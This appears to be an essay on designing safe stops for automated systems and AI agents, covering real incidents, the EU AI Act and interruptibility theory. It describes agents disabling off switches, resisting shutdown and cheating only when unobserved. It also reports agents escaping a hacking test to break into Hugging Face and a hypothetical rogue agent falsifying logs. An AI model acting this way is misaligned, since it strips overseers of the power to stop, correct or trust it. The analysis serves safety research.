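The lead locomotive had been giving off heavy smoke, but the engineer and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning. At 11:40 pm someone reported a fire. Firefighters used the emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine and put the fire out. They then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. The railway could not reach an employee with locomotive experience, so it sent a track foreman. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a controller and left.

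| Time | Pressure in the locomotive brakes (psi) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:58 pm | 69 | The lead locomotive shuts down. |
| 12:13 am | 69 | The pressure begins to fall. |
| 12:58 am | 27 | The train starts to roll. |
| 1:15 am | 14 | It reaches 65 mph and derails in the town. |

The fire and explosions destroyed 40 buildings, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes.

The train stood still for an hour, and nobody on site could have worked out how long it would stay that way. When investigators repeated the leak with the same locomotives, the pressure took 66 minutes to fall to 27 psi, and with a similar train it took 95 minutes.

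Trains also have an automatic brake that is meant to apply when air pressure drops fairly quickly, such as when a train breaks in two. This train lost only about 1 psi a minute, so the brake never engaged. Switching off the breakers didn't trigger it either.

The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine on a train full of oil, but it was a mistake to leave the train relying on brakes that needed that engine. Someone could have started another locomotive to supply air, or set more hand brakes. In the investigators' trial, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took about nine minutes, while doing the same with 18 hand brakes took about 17 minutes. Eight more minutes of work might have held the train, although 18 is near the low end of the estimated number of hand brakes it needed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing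 factors, so the shutdown explains only part of the disaster.

The locomotives had broken away and stopped on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, with the locomotives' brake pressure at zero, the front section rolled back towards the town centre and hit the other section. Railway staff then tightened the hand brakes.

A software agent can support other systems in the same hidden way. Suppose an agent renews the short-lived password that a hospital's booking system uses to reach its database. If someone terminates the agent, bookings continue until the password expires an hour later. The booking system then loses access to its database, and the person who stopped the agent may have gone home.

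### The Cruise crash

At Lac-Mégantic, a stop removed what was holding the train in place. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped and then moved again to find a better place to stop. The published investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired. A woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

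| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking. |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| 0 | The Cruise car, which has just begun to brake, hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then sets off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It registers a mismatch between its wheels as a fault and begins to stop. |
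| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond according to the type of collision. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. After a side collision, the car was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software didn't register this. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't recognise them as part of a person.

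Cruise designed the pullover to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that this term means only a stable stopped condition, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. Parking at the kerb is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but here the harm happened on the way to the kerb. Engineers therefore have to check the route to a safe state as well as the state itself.

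Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car, D the harm from driving on in that case, and T the harm from standing in the lane. Pulling over is then better only if

pD < T.

If D is a thousand times T, p must be below 0.1 per cent. A car that has just hit something it can't identify has no basis for an estimate that low.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Notes from Cruise's internal review describe a remote staff member who saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The car went from its first stop to its last in seven seconds, which left very little time for anyone in another state to understand the situation and intervene.

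California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. The investigation blamed the failure to disclose mainly on poor leadership and judgement. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that with the update the car "would have remained stationary". Remaining stationary is the right response to this crash, but it can't be a rule for every collision, because a car that stays stopped in its lane after a minor bump on a motorway may cause a second and worse crash.

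### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Stopping a system can also harm people far away who rely on it. When Anthropic withdrew two models on 12 June 2026, every agent built on them lost its model that evening.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it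 cut off everyone. The transfer agent forces the same all-or-nothing choice because it has a single credential.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of how much notice the company had. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes, without details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the written order came at 5:21 pm.

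Customers had less warning. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Claude's status notice with a time equivalent to 8:50 pm. Willison, a software developer, sent Fable 5 a test message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 pm that Friday. The cut-off came more than four and a half hours after the order, but only about 70 minutes after the status notice. According to the notice, access had already ended, so even customers who saw it had no deadline to plan around.

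Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers "found automated work frozen mid-task" and that companies hurried to switch to rival models. It doesn't describe the tasks or the effects of the interruptions. *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Gorvernment* (Rezvani, 2026) gives the most specific account. Rezvani's coding agent was changing a product's code when the work "simply stopped". Rezvani first suspected a bad setting or an expired token, then an ordinary outage, and only later found out about the order. Developers can usually restore or finish half-edited code, so an interruption like this mostly just delays the work.

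The error message that Willison received named a substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. A person can act on that, but an agent can do so only if a developer has written software that can switch models. Notion, which makes workplace software, had such a fallback. Its notice, copied in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), told customers that custom agents set to use Fable 5 would run on Opus 4.8 instead, so their work could continue.

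The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in software, though some US partners kept access to an earlier preview version, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The organisations using it for defence were also the first to get Mythos 5 back. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government cleared it for more than 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, after almost 19 days.

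It is hard to judge whether the cut prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. If that is right, attackers lost very little, because those models stayed available. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the government has not published its evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pause access itself. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

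### Doctors after routine use of AI

Fable 5 had been public for three days when it disappeared, so its users can hardly have lost the ability to work without it. Longer use may weaken that ability, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

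Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
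| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. If the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, switching the tool off after a few months would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never bought it.

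The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool. Other things may have changed when the tool arrived. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The rate with AI was also lower than the rate before the tool arrived. Loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain that, since the tool should have made up for at least some of that loss. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered both later rates.

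Still, the result is a good reason to retest premise 4 periodically. A hospital that found in 2021 that its doctors could manage without the tool can't assume they still can. The study also doesn't show how quickly a doctor's detection rate would recover after the tool was permanently removed.

### The EU's demand for a safe halt

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under paragraph 4(e), those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is better than requiring only an off switch, because the way a system stops affects whether stopping it is safe.

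But the Act doesn't define "safe state". Perez notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

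The definition by hold time makes the gaps easier to see. A provider needs to know which outcomes are acceptable, for whom, and how long the system must stay within those limits before someone takes over. The oil train at Nantes had come to a halt, but it stayed put for only about an hour after its last engine stopped. The provider also needs to know how much of the surroundings to count. The Cruise car ended up stationary and was a hazard only to the woman beneath it. A hospital's diagnostic tool that goes blank may leave patients at risk even though the software itself is safe.

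Other parts of the Act narrow these gaps a little. Providers must assess foreseeable risks, and oversight measures must be proportionate to them, so a careful provider would work out at which points its system can stop safely. But Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to believe it presents a risk, and doesn't mention a safe state. An operator could comply by shutting the system down when stopping is most dangerous.

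Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and trains, which come under separate EU laws, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. An agent that only moves money between a company's own accounts is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company would have to decide for itself where that agent can safely stop.

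## What interruptibility theory shows and what it assumes

Knowing where an agent can safely stop is of little use if the agent has learned to avoid stops. Interruptibility theory is the study of how to build agents that have no reason to avoid a stop or to cause one. Most of it consists of proofs about how idealised agents behave towards a stop. Many of the results depend on an assumption about a separate question, whether the stop itself does harm.

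### Why a learner may avoid or seek a stop

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in. Its designers valued the outdoor work more, but the robot treated their interventions as part of the task it was learning.

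Leike and colleagues built a similar problem into a computer test, the off-switch environment. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. On the way, it has to enter a cell where the simulation stops it half the time. A stopped robot stays there, still losing points, until the run ends after 100 steps. The robot can take a detour over a button that disables the stop.

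Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour, which lets the robot disable the stop, takes 14. On the direct route the robot scores 40 if nothing stops it and −100 if something does, which averages −30 when the two are equally likely. On the detour it always scores 36, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the detour and disables the stop. Leike and colleagues judge the robot by a second score, hidden from it, that counts only runs without an interruption. The direct route gets 40 on that score and the detour gets 36.

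An agent can also learn to try to get stopped. If a stopped agent scores zero from then on, an agent that expects to lose points by continuing has a reason to get itself stopped. It could misbehave until somebody presses the stop button.

In this test, a stop can't hurt anyone. The stop is meant to keep the robot from colliding with warehouse workers, but the simulation doesn't include them. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that does nothing as "safe in our environments".

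### Interruption as a forced change of policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that the agent doesn't experience it as a feature of the world. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one that people impose, such as standing still, the agent follows

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π.

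Here, I equals 1 when somebody has called for a stop and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before.

Whether it learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards different targets:

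Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. In the warehouse, Q-learning bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, carrying a box, so that value stays at 1 however often it rains. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which is the forced stop half the time, so its value falls to 0.5. A robot that uses Q-learning therefore keeps going outside, while one that uses Sarsa learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when people have forced a different one.

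"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that safe interruptibility is possible for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. This answers the worry that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it excludes cases where an action or a stop does permanent damage. The proof for the idealised agent drops this assumption, but it compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't count losses the agent has already suffered.

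The stop must also sometimes fail, because an agent that people always stop at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. Under one schedule in the proof, a stop fails with probability c/√n in a state the agent has visited n times. With c = 1, one stop in ten fails at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. The schedule has to work even if an operator tries to stop the agent at every step, so stops could probably be more reliable in practice.

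Orseau and Armstrong describe the button as leading the agent "into a safer situation", but this is an assumption about the world that their proofs don't establish.

### Ignoring a stop and preparing for it

Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on whether its estimates take account of the changes people make to its actions. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to the fact that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and Q-learning doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation is wrong, because the corrected Sarsa also learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

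Researchers trained four kinds of learner in two environments, one where a robot can disable its off switch and one where it can drink whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the robot's later moves random, so it represents self-damage. Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, a method that favours whatever policy earns the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A learner that ignores all changes to its actions can't tell a person's intervention from damage to itself. Designers can get a robot to both leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky only if they can choose which changes the learner treats as part of the world.

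A third test concerned oversight. An agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, where it earned more reward, and it could cheat in either. Before a real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and aborted the task if the agent cheated in the simulation. The agent trained with Q-learning cheated in the simulation and was caught. The agent trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the first agent, even though it earns less, because its cheating is visible.

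An agent that acts as if it will never be stopped can choose a method that does more harm when it is stopped. Suppose the transfer agent learns from rewards and can work in two ways. The quick way earns 10, but a stop halfway strands the money and brings a penalty of 20. The careful way reserves the credit before making the debit, earns 9, and loses nothing if somebody stops it. If people stop one transfer in ten halfway, the quick way earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average and the careful way earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no stop will come, which removes its reason to prepare for a stop as well as its reason to resist one. It therefore compares 10 with 9 and chooses the quick way.

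Orseau and Armstrong recognise this gap for scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 am. They want the agent to arrange its current tasks to minimise the harm from the interruption, and they say this may need a completely different solution.

### Several agents that learn from each other's stops

Stopping one agent also changes what others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn to drive fast, and they lose some reward when they get too close to the car in front. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns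 to follow too closely, because the small penalty reduces its reward less than the delays do. When Adam needs to brake for snow, he can't do so safely.

Adam's brake still works and his car still responds to him, but the other car's learning has made stopping dangerous. A test of Adam's car alone would miss this problem, which can still occur when each car's learning method is safely interruptible by itself.

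El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition because it depends on each agent finding its best policy, which in turn depends on what the other agents do. Their version, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that interruptions not prevent agents from trying every action in every state, and that what an agent learns from a given state and action not depend on how likely interruptions are. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet both requirements with a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they can't tell whether another agent chose an action or a person forced it. These agents can meet the requirements if they receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs and discard the affected experience.

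This protects what the agents learn about stops, but it doesn't make any particular stop safe. If Bob's car is close for some other reason, Adam's braking can still cause a crash.

### The off-switch game

Designers can try to give an agent a reason to let people stop it, instead of hiding stops from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

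Suppose the action is worth +10 or −4 to the person with equal probability, and only the person knows which. If the robot acts at once, the result is worth (10 − 4)/2 = 3 on average. If it defers and switching off is worth 0, the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so the result is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average, 2 more than if the robot acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains whenever the action might be good or bad.

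Now suppose that switching the robot off is worth −6, perhaps because other work depends on it. A person who believes that switching off is harmless still does so when the action is worth −4, and loses 6 instead of 4. Deferring is then worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, less than the 3 from acting at once. A robot that knows the true value therefore has a reason to bypass the switch, even though its only objective is the person's good. If the person also knows the true value, they let even the bad action go ahead, so deferring is worth (10 − 4)/2 = 3, the same as acting at once.

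| True cost of switching off | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who knows the cost | Deferring to a person who thinks it is free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because one can measure every outcome relative to being switched off. If switching off does 6 units of harm, an action worth 10 or −4 becomes worth 16 or 2 on that scale, and a rational person would always allow it. The theorem therefore holds even when switching off does harm, provided the person knows how much. A person with an emergency button may well not know.

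Ordinary mistakes have a similar effect. If switching off carries no penalty but the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 5 − 7e, and the robot should defer only if e is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine the robot's choice.

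Making the robot less certain strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, because it judges its options badly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result also assumes an AI that already tries to serve a person's interests, and that building one is an open problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

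The person in the game also decides before the robot acts, as at an approval gate. The model doesn't cover a stop between the debit and the credit, because by then part of the action has taken effect and switching off no longer means that nothing happens.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, address harm after a shutdown directly. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

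- *Obedience*: if the person requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that the person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information the person has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: the expected value to the person if the agent is shut down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent which meets three conditions, obedience, vigilance and caution, does the person no harm on average. Caution concerns harm after shutdown. They include it because an agent could satisfy the other two by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent moves a company's only copy of its passwords into its own memory. The company now has good reason never to request a shutdown, though the agent would obey if it did. Obedience and vigilance both hold, but the company has lost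 any useful power to stop the agent.

Caution is judged on the average outcome, so an agent can count as cautious even if shutting it down occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 a shutdown leaves the company 500 euros above the neutral level, because of work the agent has already finished. In the other case the shutdown interrupts the agent after a debit and costs the company 10,000 euros. The average is 0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 395 euros, so the agent counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt's model has a single shutdown request, but they note that each step of a longer task can be treated as a separate problem. If caution were required at every step, the agent would fail the requirement at the step after the debit.

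Such an agent is harder to build than to define. One older method, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. Carey and Everitt show that this leads to a weaker form of shutdown instructability under several conditions, one of which is that every policy open to the agent is already cautious, meaning that people can always stop the agent without harm. The agent also doesn't prepare for a shutdown request. A later variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare without giving it a reason to influence the request, but its guarantee still relies on the assumption that the resulting agent is cautious.

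Carey and Everitt propose a method that imposes all three conditions as constraints. They concede that applying it directly requires knowing the person's true values, and that anyone who knew those could build an agent to pursue them. They suggest penalties on large or irreversible effects as a rough substitute for caution. Such a penalty might discourage the debit, but if it compares each step with doing nothing, it can't penalize the harm of stopping after the debit.

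Another option is to put harmlessness into a definition. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that it will in some cases, provided the new setting doesn't let the agent "play dead" in a state that only resembles a shutdown. They base their proofs on a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and note that this set can be restricted to harmless shutdowns. The proofs still hold under that restriction, but engineers have to work out which real situations belong in the set.

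Carey and Everitt acknowledge that directly switching off a complex system, such as one running an electricity network, may be dangerous. They write that the agent would ideally end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. Shutting down then includes the handover, so an agent that just stopped after the debit wouldn't have shut down properly.

### The shutdown problem

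In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise works competently. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon summarise his two main results in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The first is that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. The second is that an agent that distinguishes outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent could meet all three of Thornley's requirements and still leave 10,000 euros stranded, because none of them requires the shutdown to be harmless.

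Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real systems. In tests, some models have acted to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that neither the informal nor the formal version of the problem supports fears of catastrophe without substantial further assumptions, and that the proposed remedies make models perform worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown produces agents that reliably accept correction. The main uncertainty is whether they would still do so in situations unlike their training.

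Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have no preference between a run that ends early and one that ends late, but would still prefer better results among runs of the same length. It would then have no reason to give up anything for a longer run, and unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it wouldn't have to be uncertain about its goals. But the people affected may care a great deal if a run ends one step after the debit.

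*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI sits inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities can get out, press the button and switch itself off. A less capable AI can't reach the button, so it pursues its secondary goal of doing useful work. Conitzer first argues that if the AI is too capable and shuts down, there is "no harm done", then lists problems with this argument.

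Conitzer proves an informal theorem that, under four assumptions, developers who use this design will never create a dangerous AI. The first assumption is that for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to reach the button. The others are that developers test an AI between those two levels before they try more powerful AIs, that the AI they test presses the button at once, and that the developers then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents them mainly to show what could go wrong.

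The theorem leaves out what happens to people who rely on the AI, which Conitzer discusses separately as a problem of dependence. The AI may fail to reach the button for a long time while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then one day find a way to reach it. Returning to an earlier model may help if the damage isn't too immediate, but the discovery that let the newer AI reach the button may also work for the older one. Conitzer therefore favours barriers that an AI either passes immediately or never passes, so that any shutdown comes before people depend on the AI. For a transfer agent with this goal, the button would have to be out of reach between the debit and the credit.

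Benavoli and colleagues look for a preference that makes an agent comply with a stop however much its work is worth. Suppose the agent values compliance at 100 and each completed task at 10. If more than 10 tasks remain, resisting a stop is worth more than complying, so the agent resists. Enough remaining work will outweigh any finite bonus for compliance. An infinite bonus would prevent that, but the agent could then no longer use ordinary arithmetic to tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 5.

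In their solution, the agent first compares options by whether they comply with the current instruction to stop or continue, and considers the value of its work only to break ties. No amount of work can then outweigh an instruction to stop, and the agent still works well when nobody asks it to stop.

This ranking depends on Benavoli and colleagues' requirement that the value of an emergency stop not depend on the task. For the transfer agent, though, a stop before the debit costs nothing and a stop after it can cost 10,000 euros. They leave such harm to be handled outside the agent. They argue that shutting down an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is present, and that designers need only ensure that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". But Air France 447 had qualified pilots, and the handover still failed. The proof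 can guarantee that the agent complies with a stop, but the safety of the stop depends on people and equipment that the proof doesn't cover.

### Letting the agent judge whether a stop is safe

The transfer agent may know that a credit is outstanding when the person at the button doesn't. This suggests letting an agent refuse or delay a stop that it judges unsafe. In the off-switch game, a robot that correctly believes a stop costs 6 does better by 1 if it bypasses a person who thinks the stop is free. But if the robot is mistaken and the stop really is free, bypassing the person gives 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2. If r is the probability that the robot is right, bypassing helps only when

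r − 2(1 − r) > 0, or r > 2/3.

People often want to stop an agent because they suspect that its data or judgement is faulty, so its estimate of r is least trustworthy when they try to stop it. If an attacker controls the agent, the attacker can also use its right to refuse.

An exemption also changes the agent's incentives before any stop is issued. If it may refuse a stop while a transfer is half finished, it can avoid all stops by always having one half finished. For example, an agent whose transfers take three seconds each could start a new one every two seconds. If it earns a reward for each completed transfer, ordinary learning could lead it to this pattern without any intent to escape control, because it would lose no time to stops. Carey and Everitt's caution condition would rule out such an agent, because shutting it down would always strand money mid-transfer.

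It would be even worse for the agent to rank the exemption above its duty to comply. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a strict rule against killing could forbid a robot to drive at all, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Almost every stop carries some risk too, so an agent with a strict rule against harmful stops could refuse nearly all of them. Benavoli and colleagues consider the duty to shut down easier to implement because the instruction is relatively clear. An exemption for unsafe stops would bring back the uncertainty that a plain duty avoids. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on preventing agents from resisting a stop but have no robust solution, which is another reason not to give agents new grounds for resisting.

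An agent can share what it knows without having the power to refuse a stop. If it truthfully tells the person that a stop costs 6, the value of deferring rises from 2 to 3. If it reports a cost of 6 when the stop is free, the person allows the bad action and the value falls from 5 to 3. In this example, a false report can therefore do as much damage as a wrongful refusal, but the person can check the report against the bank's records and can still press the button.

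Designers can also decide in advance what an agent does when it is stopped. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the imposed policy can include actions, such as a robot stepping away from a cliff. For the transfer agent, the policy could be to make the one outstanding credit and then halt. The agent would have no say in whether to stop, and people would have chosen its last step before anything went wrong. But a routine chosen in advance can be wrong for the situation, as it was when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman beneath it.

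## Choosing between an immediate cut and an orderly withdrawal

Designers can specify an agent's last step in advance, but when an alarm goes off, somebody still has to decide whether to let the agent take it. An immediate cut ends all of the agent's authority at once, whatever it is doing. An orderly withdrawal bars new work, lets chosen steps finish, runs any undo steps and then removes the remaining authority.

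### The case for each

An immediate cut is the obvious choice when nobody can vouch for an agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an internal test of their hacking abilities, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A grace period would only have given the intruders more time.

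If an attacker controls a company's own agent, a five-minute grace period could give the attacker time to empty the account. An uncompromised agent that has debited one account needs perhaps a second to credit the other. An immediate cut denies the attacker those five minutes. It is also easy to carry out, because the person on duty doesn't need to know what the agent was working on.

Many withdrawals have nothing to do with an attack. A company may be replacing a model, ending a supplier's contract or reducing permissions after a review. In these cases the agent has almost certainly not been compromised, so an immediate cut prevents very little harm and can leave its work unfinished.

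Even in an emergency, some work may have to continue. US law lets a court close a workplace that poses an imminent danger, but Perez points out that the order can't keep out the people needed to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner". The court normally has no reason to distrust those people, but a company that suspects its agent needs somebody else to finish the work.

### Cutting off the agent but not its work

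A company can treat an agent and its unfinished work separately. It cuts off the agent immediately and winds up the work in an orderly way:

1. Bar new grants. The agent gets no new tasks or permissions, and can't create credentials or start other agents.
2. Fence the actions that nobody can undo, so that services refuse them even if the agent's requests are already on their way.
3. Hand the outstanding steps to a different trusted party, who completes or reverses them.
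4. Confirm the result from the services' own records.
5. Decide whether the agent gets any authority back.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical agent that spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations and creating credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of its access. While the agent can still create credentials, any list of what to revoke may already be out of date, which is why blocking new grants comes before revoking existing ones. The agent also sends its operator falsified logs, so there is good reason to check that the revocation worked using records the agent can't alter.

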